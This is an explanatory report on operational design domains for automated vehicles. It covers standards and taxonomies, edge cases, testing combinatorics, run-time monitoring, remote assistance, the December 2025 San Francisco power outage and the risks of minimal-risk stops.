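# Operational design domains and the long tail of edge cases in automated driving

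## What is an operational design domain, and why do automated vehicles have one?

An operational design domain (ODD, or "domain") is the set of conditions for which engineers design an automated vehicle: the roads, speeds, weather, hours and places in which it may drive itself. Automated vehicles have domains because nobody knows how to prepare them for everything that can happen on a public road.

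Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, carries passengers in California in driverless cars and describes its domain in filings to state regulators. Under its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (August 2026), the cars could use freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at any speed limit, by day or night. They could drive in any rain or fog, but not without a human driver when snow or ice had built up widely on the roadway. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes snowier weather as work in progress. Maps mark the service area, and Waymo says the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the current northern boundary on 21 November 2025.

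This is a wide domain. An older permit, described in an undated California DMV notice, allowed the cars only in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits of at most 65 mph, and in weather no worse than rain and light fog. The current domain has narrowed since August. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026, after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in every market, including those outside the DMV's authority, but kept operating on surface streets.

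### The definition and the levels of automation

Most engineers and regulators take their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote it with the standards body ISO. It defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a given driving system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". Those conditions include environmental, geographic and time-of-day limits, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road features.

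A feature has only one domain, however many attributes define it, and it works as designed only while every attribute is within its limits. One of SAE International's examples is a feature for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings. Fog would put the car outside that domain even if the lane markings were still good. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set the limits with revenue or risk management in mind, so the car may be capable of driving well on a road outside its domain.

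Distinguishing the levels of automation requires three more terms. The *driving task* is the real-time work of driving: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task for sustained periods. *Fallback* is the response when the system fails or the car leaves its domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or system brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces crash risk when the trip cannot or should not continue.

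SAE International's scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system drives within a domain and relies on a person for fallback. For example, if a feature for freeway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it signals the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A Level 4 system also has a domain but performs the fallback itself. After a failure, it might switch on the hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help, and the passenger can stay asleep. Waymo's taxis fit this description.

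ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for describing domains, calls the domain of a Level 5 system "unlimited", but the system only has to cope where a typically skilled human driver reasonably could, within its region of the world. SAE International expects even a Level 5 system to pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, on glare ice or on a flooded road.

A car can reach a minimal risk condition by leaving the traffic lanes or returning to a depot. Stopping in its current lane can also meet the definition, even if the car blocks the street.

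### Designed conditions, actual conditions and the map

People use "domain" loosely, sometimes for what a car is built to handle and sometimes for whatever it is driving through. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, attributes part of the confusion to J3016, which does not define "operating condition" and has no name for the larger world from which engineers pick out a domain. Shakeri calls that world, which includes the terrain, roads, weather and traffic in which vehicles move, the *operational domain*. The *operational design domain* is the subset for which engineers have built a particular system.

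Shakeri's formal version makes the difference easy to see. Every attribute has a value at a time *t* and a place (*x*, *y*), and a domain consists of conditions on those values. For a system that may drive only on motorways, without pedestrians and below 60 km/h, the conditions are:

- road type (*t*, *x*, *y*) = motorway
- pedestrian present (*t*, *x*, *y*) = false
- speed (*t*, *x*, *y*) < 60 km/h

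The car is inside its domain when all of these conditions hold at once. If someone climbs over the barrier and walks onto the motorway, the pedestrian condition fails and the car is outside its domain, even though it has not crossed a geographic boundary. Once the person has left, the same stretch of road is inside the domain again.

A geographical boundary, often called a geofence, constrains only a vehicle's position, *x* and *y*. It is the part of a domain that the public sees, because it determines who can order a ride, and it is often the part that changes. In the August 2026 filing, Waymo noted that everything in its description except the area had stayed the same since March 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that in late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San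 Diego and the Bay Area. The November freeway ban instead removed a type of road from within the map. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the DMV had found an "imminent hazard".

On 18 November, a week after the permit changed, heavy rain and local flooding led Waymo to suspend its Bay Area service, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had been unable to get through flooded streets in San Francisco and had caused traffic jams. The following Monday Waymo stopped rides again, this time ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

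Read literally, Waymo's approved domain includes those flooded streets, because its weather entry covers all rain, fog "and other conditions" and excludes only snow and ice. The cars could not drive there, however, and the company eventually kept them out by stopping the service. Waymo's filing allows it to restrict its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. On any given day, the conditions in which the taxis run can therefore be much narrower than those in the approved description.

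Some changes are too brief to count as leaving the domain. For example, SAE International describes a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where the paint is worn. The feature can continue for a while by using a digital map or following the car ahead, and it prompts a human to take over only if the lines do not become visible again. The system determines when the lapse has lasted too long.

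### Edge cases and the long tail

In most engineering, an edge case is a problem that appears at an extreme of a system's operation. In automated driving, the term has come to mean a rare or unusual situation, and companies sometimes use it to play down embarrassing incidents. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to that use in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from or under-represented in a system's training data, the recorded examples from which a machine-learning system learns patterns.

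On this definition, an edge case can be something that people see every day. Heavy parkas will be missing if developers collect data only in summer, as will high-visibility vests if their test cars avoid construction zones. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction sites. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that an earlier classification lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, even though the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

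Schmidt and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Let *x* be a sensor reading such as a camera image, *y* its correct label, and *D* the training set. The pair is a corner case, their word for an edge case, if and only if

*P*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0,

meaning that the training set gives such a pair almost no probability. It follows that developers can abolish any particular corner case by adding examples of it. Once they have trained on fog, fog is no longer a corner case.

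That definition may be too simple. Koopman points to a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, so a car can still mishandle a situation that is in its training data. Schmidt and colleagues accept that a child running out from behind a parked car is dangerous however many examples the training set holds. Koopman also holds that any mistake a car makes without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, but a term that applies only after an error is useless for predicting one. Defining an edge case more broadly, as a situation that a system's design, tests or training data cover poorly or not at all, avoids most of these problems.

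Some situations are missing from the data because they are rare in the world. Koopman compares them to lottery prizes. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably conclude that the grand prize does not exist, since the odds of winning it are about 1 in 292 million. Severe crashes are also very rare per mile, but they are the outcome that matters most.

Koopman expects these rare events to form a *long tail*, or heavy tail, a distribution in which very many kinds of event are each rare but together too frequent to ignore. Engineers could work through them if there were only a few. Suppose that 10,000 kinds of odd event each occur once in 100 million miles. A driver could go a lifetime without meeting any particular one, but a fleet of taxis would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average.

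An edge case can consist entirely of familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign on a pole, with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is a pedestrian, and the car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then drive on. If the person is holding the pole up, the person is a construction worker, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains stop signs, poles and people, but the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Other clues are unreliable, because the worker may not be wearing a bright vest as they should, and the construction site may be out of sight round the corner.

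### Why engineers shrink the road

A rule book for driving on any road would have to list every situation and the correct response. Twenty features that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations, and a street has far more than twenty. The list would need local knowledge too. Koopman mentions road closures for foot races, the chaos outside schools on the first day of term, and students who dash across a busy road from the bus a few minutes before class. The world also keeps changing, so a complete list would soon have gaps. Nobody can write such a list, so engineers limit the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive.

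Restricting the operational design domain works very well when developers can make it small enough. Driverless shuttles have run at airports for decades, and SAE International classes such vehicles as Level 4. They follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep out people, traffic and weather. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower level, because the difficulty of automated driving depends largely on the domain.

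A taxi service cannot put barriers round a city, but it can exclude snow, and with it every combination of conditions that involves snow. It can also exclude freeways, and so avoid every high-speed construction zone. But engineers can exclude only conditions that they can name beforehand and that the car or a fleet manager can recognise in time. Road type and snow qualify, but nobody would have thought to list a hand resting on a pole in a permit. Much of the long tail therefore stays inside the domain, and a company encounters more of it as it expands to more cities and drives more miles. The standard ISO 21448 covers dangers of this kind, in which the car does the wrong thing even though nothing has broken.

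Robotaxi companies handle some of the remaining situations with *remote assistance*, in which a person at a distance helps when the system cannot manage on its own. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops at unannounced roadworks inside its domain. A remote assistant supplies a path around them, and the ADS does the driving. Koopman sees this practice as the industry's unspoken admission that it cannot train systems to handle the whole long tail, and he thinks robotaxis could not yet do without it outside very restricted domains. Remote assistance helps only if the system detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases.

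## How is a domain written down, and what does the description leave out?

Developers describe a domain by setting a limit for each condition on a list covering roads, weather and traffic. Two standards supply such a list for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Khastgir (2020) drew up the earlier one, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a British specification better known as PAS 1883. ISO used the same structure for its international standard, ISO 34503, whose first edition of August 2023 is still current.

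### The taxonomy

Both standards are taxonomies, which sort conditions into a hierarchy. The top level has three branches.

| Branch | Main attributes | Examples of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | zones, roads, junctions, special structures such as tunnels, fixed structures, temporary structures such as roadworks | lane width, radius of curves, speed limit |
| Environmental conditions | weather, airborne particles, light, connectivity | rain in mm/h, wind in m/s, light in lux |
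| Dynamic elements | other traffic, the automated vehicle itself | types of road user, traffic density, the vehicle's own speed |

Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, even if its state changes, so ISO includes traffic lights and movable bridges. ISO also added details that the British version lacked, such as blurred lane markings, roadside snowbanks and mobile work zones.

Khastgir defines many everyday words with numbers. Light rain falls at less than 2.5 mm/h, moderate rain at up to 7.6, heavy rain at up to 50 and violent rain at up to 100, and anything above that is a cloudburst. Developers must also state the period and area over which they average the rainfall, because it can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. Snowfall is hard to measure directly, so Khastgir grades it by visibility, which is more than 1 km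 in light snow and less than 500 m in heavy snow.

Khastgir's main worked example comes from the Capri project, which ran a trial off the public roads at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The vehicle could drive only in shared spaces, in wind of up to 15 m/s, rain of up to 10 mm/h and light or moderate snow. Khastgir prints this domain as a checklist and as a set of sentences, but the two do not quite agree. The checklist permits only shallow snow and standing water on the ground, while the sentences permit both without mentioning depth. Checklists also cannot easily show how conditions depend on each other, for example that a car might be able to use motorways only when it is not raining.

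### Conditions that the developer does not mention

No developer fills in every line of the taxonomy, so readers need rules for interpreting the gaps. Under ISO's rules, an attribute includes everything below it in the hierarchy. A developer who permits "rain" therefore permits cloudbursts, and must specify light rain if the car can't handle anything heavier. Naming a zone also permits everything inside it, except what the developer explicitly excludes.

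A definition may omit some attributes altogether. A *permissive* definition allows anything omitted, while a *restrictive* one excludes it. ASAM, the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems, explains the difference in a concept paper for OpenODD, its language for describing domains. If a developer leaves the definition blank, the permissive convention allows every road, road user and type of weather in the taxonomy, and the restrictive convention allows none.

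ASAM recommends considering the restrictive convention for the definition as a whole and quotes an argument for it from Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021). The argument is that the real world may contain conditions missing from the taxonomy. Engineers are unlikely to have designed a car specifically for a condition nobody foresaw, so it falls outside the domain under SAE International's definition. A permissive definition leaves its status unclear. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), which translates domains into a configuration language, also sets aside permissive definitions.

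Connected Places Catapult also wants developers to tie each description to one version of the language. Otherwise, if a later version of the taxonomy added an entry for delivery robots, an old permissive definition would allow them, although nobody had tested the car with them.

The restrictive convention is the safer of the two, but it achieves less than it seems to. A computer can compare the street with the definition only on listed attributes, so the car has no entry to check an unforeseen object against, even if the definition formally excludes it. ISO's rule about zones also makes a restrictive definition largely permissive once the developer has drawn a boundary on a map.

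### A format that computers can read

Regulators and engineers can read a domain described in ordinary sentences, but simulators and other software need a stricter format. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on 3 April 2025 to provide one. Developers can write a domain in YAML (a plain-text data format), a spreadsheet, or ASAM's language for test scenarios, and can convert it between these formats. The OpenODD concept paper requires every definition to classify each situation as either inside or outside the domain.

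This lets software compare domains. In one of ASAM's examples, a city expects automated vehicles to cope with dense traffic, cyclists, fog, rain and snow. A manufacturer offers a vehicle whose domain includes rain and medium traffic but excludes cyclists, fog and snow. The comparison shows four mismatches, so the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself there. The city's traffic also moves at up to 60 km/h while the vehicle's own limit is 50 km/h, but that difference is harmless if the vehicle can cope with faster traffic around it.

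Version 1.0.0 is still current. According to its *Current enrollments*, ASAM now keeps OpenODD and its sister standards in maintenance mode, making small changes continuously. At least one large manufacturer has adopted the language. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported in March 2026 that a Volkswagen engineer had described its use at MOIA America, the group's autonomous-mobility affiliate.

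A successful comparison shows only that two descriptions match. ASAM accepts that a domain can be complete only relative to a taxonomy, and that no taxonomy covers everything.

### A sample domain for an urban taxi

Here is a short domain for an imaginary driverless taxi.

| Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Zone | inside a mapped boundary around the city centre |
| Roads | distributor and minor roads with speed limits of up to 50 km/h |
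| Junctions | crossroads and T-junctions, with or without traffic lights |
| Rain | any rain except heavy rain |
| Snow and fog | none |
| Wind | up to 15 m/s on average |
| Light | daylight, or darkness on streets with street lights |
| Road users | cars, vans, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Any other type of road, junction, precipitation or road user | excluded |

On a dry, calm afternoon the taxi waits at a red light inside the boundary, on a street with a 30 km/h limit. A bus stands in front of it and two cyclists wait alongside. Every condition holds, so the taxi is inside its domain.

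The next morning, light snow is falling on the same street. The taxi is now outside its domain, even if the road is still clear.

A week later, rain falls on the taxi at 20 mm/h for four minutes during a shower, while a weather station three kilometres away records an average of 6 mm/h for the hour. The table does not define "heavy", so nobody can tell from it whether the taxi is inside its domain. Even with Khastgir's threshold of 7.6 mm/h, the answer depends on where and over how long the rain is measured. The taxi is inside its domain by the station's hourly average but outside it by a one-minute average taken at the taxi. ISO would also let the developer permit up to two minutes of heavy rain, and the taxi would then leave its domain halfway through the burst.

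The developer can fix the entry by adding a threshold, an averaging period and a place of measurement, but documents define heavy rain differently. The lexicon of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme linked to SAE International, defines it as anything above 0.3 inches (7.6 mm) an hour, with no upper limit (AVSC, 2020). A taxi permitted to drive in heavy rain could therefore drive in a cloudburst under the consortium's definition but not under Khastgir's, although Khastgir lets developers choose other bands. Khastgir also lists flooded roads and standing water as road-surface conditions, separately from rain, and Waymo's trouble with flooded streets in November shows why the distinction matters.

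AVSC warns that the words used to describe a domain may not correspond to anything the car measures. A developer may write "moderate rain" as a proxy for how much the rain obstructs the car's sensors, so that people have a reasonable idea of when the service will run. Fine spray from a lorry might obstruct the sensors more than a steady shower does. Ryan and McDermid (2024) similarly observe in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that these descriptions rest on a human understanding of how conditions vary.

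### The world's attributes and the vehicle's domain

Two taxis with different sensors can thus have different limits in the same rain. A domain belongs to a particular vehicle and changes whenever engineers alter its sensors or design. Shakeri therefore argues that the ISO and British Standards Institution taxonomies of operational *design* domains are really taxonomies of the wider *operational* domain.

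The repair that Shakeri proposes is to define the world first and then cut the vehicle's domain out of it. Let each attribute *A*<sub>i</sub> have a set of possible values *D*<sub>i</sub>. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations of those values:

OD = *D*<sub>1</sub> × *D*<sub>2</sub> × … × *D*<sub>n</sub>

A *specification* is a finite list of statements about the attributes. The vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of combinations that satisfy the specification:

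ODD = { *c* ∈ OD : *c* satisfies the specification }

Suppose that there are only two attributes, the road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether a pedestrian is present. The operational domain then has 3 × 2 = 6 members. If the specification demands a motorway without pedestrians, the vehicle's domain has one member. If the developer forgets to mention pedestrians, the domain has two members under the permissive assumption that Shakeri uses, and the vehicle may share the motorway with people on foot.

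The criticism is partly about terminology. ISO 34503 has a separate entry for "operational domain", and ISO expects each developer to write a definition for a specific system. The standard also distinguishes the conditions a vehicle is designed for from the *target operational domain*, where the developer intends to deploy it, and the *current operational domain*, the conditions around it now. But Shakeri's version makes explicit that buying better sensors changes the specification without changing the world. His version does not help with conditions that nobody has listed, because the set OD contains only combinations of listed attributes.

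### Ten attributes and ten million combinations

Even a short list produces a very large operational domain. Ten attributes with five values each have

5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625

combinations. At one test a minute, day and night, a single simulator would need more than 18 years to run them all. With twenty such attributes there would be about 95 trillion combinations.

A developer who restricts the domain by excluding one of the five values of every attribute removes almost nine-tenths of the combinations. The remaining 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 are still too many to test one by one.

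Software testers often deal with this problem by testing all *pairs* of values instead. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values:

45 × 25 = 1,125

Each test sets all ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs of values. Covering every possible pair takes at least 25 tests, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. If heavy rain and worn lane markings together are enough to make the car leave its lane, one of these tests should reveal it.

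Testing all pairs can miss a failure that needs three values together. A car might fail to see a cyclist only when a low sun reflects off a wet road. The tests may include a cyclist on a wet road at night, a cyclist in low sun on a dry road, and a wet road in low sun without a cyclist. These tests cover every relevant pair, and the car would pass them all. Each test covers 120 of the 15,000 possible triples of values, so forty tests can cover at most 4,800, less than a third.

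Dividing a continuous quantity into five bands also hides failures. Rain at 8 mm/h and rain at 45 mm/h both count as heavy in Khastgir's bands, so a test at one rate may be counted as covering the other. A combination of attributes also does not determine what a cyclist does next, which scenario catalogues cover instead.

### Koopman and Fratrik's list

Koopman and Fratrik's 2019 paper *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* lists what they had found relevant in their work on autonomous vehicles. Typical descriptions of a domain covered road types, geography, speed and weather, then added "other" constraints. Koopman and Fratrik thought these descriptions were too simple, because the list of "other" constraints could be very long.

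Koopman and Fratrik's domain factors include terrain, weather, infrastructure and communications, much like those in the later standards. They also include traffic laws, social norms and how drivers negotiate with each other. Some of these vary by place. For example, some stop signs are blue, and some let drivers turning right keep moving. The age of the map matters too, because roadworks or hurricane evacuation rules may have made it out of date. Koopman and Fratrik also ask developers to state which rare things they intend the car to handle, such as toll booths and police traffic stops.

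The objects on the list include guard rails, street dining, funeral processions, farm animals, washed-out bridges and low-flying aircraft. The list also has harmless things that a sensor may mistake for obstacles, such as a bouncing drink can or a steel joint in a bridge. The events include passengers in distress, civilians directing traffic, attempted carjackings, and people using chairs to reserve parking spaces.

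Koopman and Fratrik combine the domain with objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and its faults. For every combination, the developer must either ensure that the car handles it or declare it out of bounds. They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, and add that a combination can be dangerous even when engineers have dealt with each of its factors separately.

They call their own list "almost certainly incomplete", which is plausible because its entries came from experience with particular projects. The list can still stop a developer from overlooking a problem that someone else has already found. But a longer list also creates more combinations, and *ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, reports that no guidance exists on how detailed a domain should be.

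### Events inside the permitted area

Suppose the traffic lights fail at a crossroads in the sample taxi's zone, and a police officer directs traffic from the road. The weather is dry, the road is permitted, and the officer counts as a pedestrian, so the taxi is inside its domain according to the table. Unlike the shower, this case has a clear answer under the written domain, but that answer may be wrong because nothing in the table establishes that the taxi can understand the officer's gestures.

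The standards deliberately leave behaviour out of the description. For ISO, a domain describes the operating conditions, and a scenario adds what the people and vehicles in them do. AVSC likewise places the behaviour of other road users outside "a reasonable description of an ODD", although it wants manufacturers to consider that behaviour when they argue that their vehicles are safe. This keeps descriptions short, but a car can be within its domain while people around it do things it wasn't designed to handle. Authorities and engineers also differ on other boundaries. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, found that existing approaches were consistent on road geometry but not on whether visibility and traffic density help to define a domain.

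Local customs are easier to describe if developers start from particular streets. AVSC recommends mapping the routes first and then recording their weather, customs and peculiarities, because labels such as "minor arterial" are subjective and hide differences between roads. This method can reveal things that recur, such as residents putting chairs in parking spaces or a certain underpass flooding.

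Both taxonomies do include roadworks, so the developer of the sample taxi could add a line excluding them. For long-term work zones, AVSC suggests that the developer may need to update the description. But a crew can close a lane after the taxi has set off with a passenger. With roadworks excluded, the taxi would be outside its domain when it reached the cones, and would still have to do something safe.

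## How does a vehicle stay inside its domain, and who enforces the limits?

A driverless taxi stays inside its domain by planning a route along permitted roads and checking the conditions around it against its limits. If it cannot continue, it has to stop. Remote assistants can help a car that is stuck, and regulators can shrink the domain.

### From the route to the stop

Route planning handles the limits that a map can show. The planner treats the city as a network of road segments, deletes every segment that breaks a limit, and searches for the best route through the rest. For the sample taxi, it would delete streets outside the boundary or with speed limits above 50 km/h. It can also delete a street for a few hours if the city has announced a closure.

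During the trip, the car has to determine everything else for itself. Some attributes are much easier to measure than others.

| Attribute | How the car determines it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Position | satellite signals, and matching sensor readings to a map | tall buildings and tunnels block the signals |
| Its own speed | wheel sensors | very little |
| Road type, speed limit | looking up its position on the map | the map may be out of date |
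| Rain, fog | a windscreen sensor, and the lost range of cameras and laser scanners | spray from a lorry resembles rain |
| Road friction | weather, the look of the surface, wheel slip | direct evidence comes only when the tyres start to slip |
| A gesture | a learned model that interprets camera images | the meaning depends on who is gesturing and why |

Friction matters because it limits how fast the car can safely go. Suppose that a car travels at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and brakes with deceleration *a*. It can stop for a stationary obstacle within its sensor range *r* only if

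*v* *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *r*.

With a detection range of 100 m, a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 97 km/h. If a slippery surface halves the deceleration, the safe speed falls to 72 km/h. The car can measure its speed almost exactly but has to estimate the deceleration. Weather is an imperfect guide because, as Koopman notes, spilled liquids, oil or sand can make a dry road slippery.

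Gestures have no unit of measurement. In one of Koopman's examples, a car near a school must stay stopped while someone holds out a stop paddle, but should disregard a paddle that hangs loosely at the person's side. A developer could exclude "people directing traffic" from the domain, but the car would still have to recognise that someone was directing traffic, which is much of the original problem.

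The monitoring software also has to anticipate when the vehicle will leave its domain. At 50 km/h, a taxi reaches a boundary 500 m away in 36 seconds, and the map shows the boundary in advance. There may be several minutes' warning of a snowstorm, but there is none of a pedestrian who climbs onto a motorway. Developers can gain time by setting working limits inside the formal ones. The sample taxi might start looking for a place to park when the average wind reaches 12 m/s, although its domain extends to 15 m/s. If it resumes only when the average falls below 10 m/s, it will not keep stopping and starting as the wind varies.

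When a vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, it must either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or begin a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, the driving that leads to a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) takes this rule from ISO 34503. A taxi with nobody at the wheel can only perform the manoeuvre. It might clear the junction, turn into a quieter street and park.

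If the car detects late that it has left its domain, it has to perform its fallback manoeuvre in conditions its ordinary driving was not designed for. The fallback therefore has to work in a wider range of conditions than the domain itself. For example, a taxi whose domain excludes snow must still be able to reach the kerb in a snowstorm.

### Narrowing the domain after a fault

A car's abilities can change during a trip even when road conditions stay the same. In 2018 Colwell and colleagues proposed shrinking the domain at run time to a *restricted operational domain*, the part of the original domain that the vehicle can still handle in its current state. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a sensor failure that shortens the distance at which the car detects objects. The car can continue in a degraded mode and may complete its trip.

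If a fault cuts the sensor range from 100 m to 40 m, the stopping formula lowers the highest safe speed on the dry road from 97 km/h to 56 km/h. A taxi on city streets with a limit of 50 km/h could keep going, while one on a freeway would have to slow down and leave the freeway.

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the architecture Colwell and colleagues proposed. Health monitors check the car's components and report to a software manager, which works out the current restrictions. A separate monitor checks whether the car is operating within them, and a supervisor then selects a mode such as an emergency manoeuvre. The review argues that the car's ordinary tactical decisions, such as whether to overtake, should also take account of what it can still do, and that a supervisory layer that intervenes when something goes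 wrong is not enough.

To narrow its operating domain while driving, a car must detect its own faults. A dead camera is easy to detect, but one that has shifted slightly in its mount may still produce plausible images. Developers must also work out which restriction each fault requires, and faults, like road conditions, can combine in many ways.

Koopman and several co-authors had a related idea for handling changes in the surroundings. They divide the domain into smaller "micro" domains, each with its own driving behaviour. On an icy road, for example, the car drives more slowly and carefully. This is less drastic than excluding ice altogether, but the car has to recognise ice before it can change its behaviour.

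### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies use remote assistants when a car is working properly but its software cannot determine how to proceed. At Waymo, "fleet response" agents answer questions that the driving software sends them about particular situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from *remote driving*, in which a person at a distance steers or brakes in real time. A remote assistant gives only information or advice. Koopman thinks companies use the word "advice" to understate the job. If a car cannot detect whether a traffic light is red and requests help, the assistant's answer determines whether the car enters the junction.

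Koopman gives four conditions that remote assistance must meet to be safe.

An automated car has to detect when it needs help. Koopman once slowed down because something looked odd about a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin to see. A car that recognised the person and the dog with high confidence might have driven between them without requesting help.

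The assistant has to understand the scene, and a live picture may not be enough. It may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was struck, whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether something is under the tyres. The assistant may need to watch a recording of what happened beforehand.

The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer, while traffic keeps moving. Even then, company policy may forbid the assistant from moving the car remotely.

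Finally, the company has to limit the assistant's own mistakes, since the car often cannot catch them. If the car requested help because it could not detect the traffic light's colour, it cannot check the assistant's answer. Koopman calls for training, qualification and monitoring of assistants.

Koopman says that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these conditions. That claim is a little too easy to satisfy, because almost any driving error counts as a failure to request help in time. The conditions are more useful for distinguishing a car that never requested help from one that did and received no response, since these problems need different remedies.

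### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the failure affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. The outage caused a spike in these requests, a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots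 in waves.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a system can jam. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and ten assistants, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Together, the assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request every two hours, so 500 requests arrive per hour and the assistants are idle more than half the time.

Now let the lights fail, so that each moving car asks three times an hour. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 3,000 requests an hour, far more than the assistants can answer. Cars stop and wait until the number still moving, *M*, satisfies

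3*M* = 1,200, so *M* = 400.

The other 600 cars are stopped in the street. At 1,200 answers an hour, each waits about half an hour for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give. Just keeping up with the full fleet would take 25 assistants.

Koopman's third condition failed here, at least for the cars in the backlog, which requested help when nobody was free to respond. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He wants companies to plan staffing for such surges, including those caused by disasters they have not yet experienced, such as hurricanes and earthquakes.

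More staff would not have solved everything. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and a car without a connection cannot reach an assistant. Some robotaxis blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the company treats each car as independent.

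Waymo's main technical remedy was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. Reducing the number of requests shortens the queue for human assistants, but it also means that fewer of the cars' decisions are checked by a person. The change is an improvement if those decisions were nearly always right, but Waymo does not say in its account how often the assistants overruled them.

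### When a stop is dangerous

Automated vehicles usually respond to uncertainty by stopping, but a stopped car can cause a crash. Brettin and co-authors simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line, with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that stopping this way could be unsafe under their assumptions. According to BSI Flex 1886, a British guidance document for remote operation, stopping in a straight line may not be low-risk in many driving situations.

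Where and when the car stops matters too. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affect safety after a fault. Stopping on a level crossing or in rising floodwater may be worse than driving another fifty metres. Stopping outside a fire station may be safe for the passenger but endanger people elsewhere by blocking fire engines.

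A *minimal risk condition* is not necessarily safe. Brettin and colleagues distinguish it from a *safe state*, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. The best available stop may still be too dangerous, in which case the mistake was letting the car get into that situation.

Remote driving can create this situation. Suppose a car reaches roadworks outside its domain and a remote driver takes over to steer it through, but the connection fails halfway. The automated system now has to stop the car in a place it was never designed for. The car could hit a worker, or brake hard and be struck from behind.

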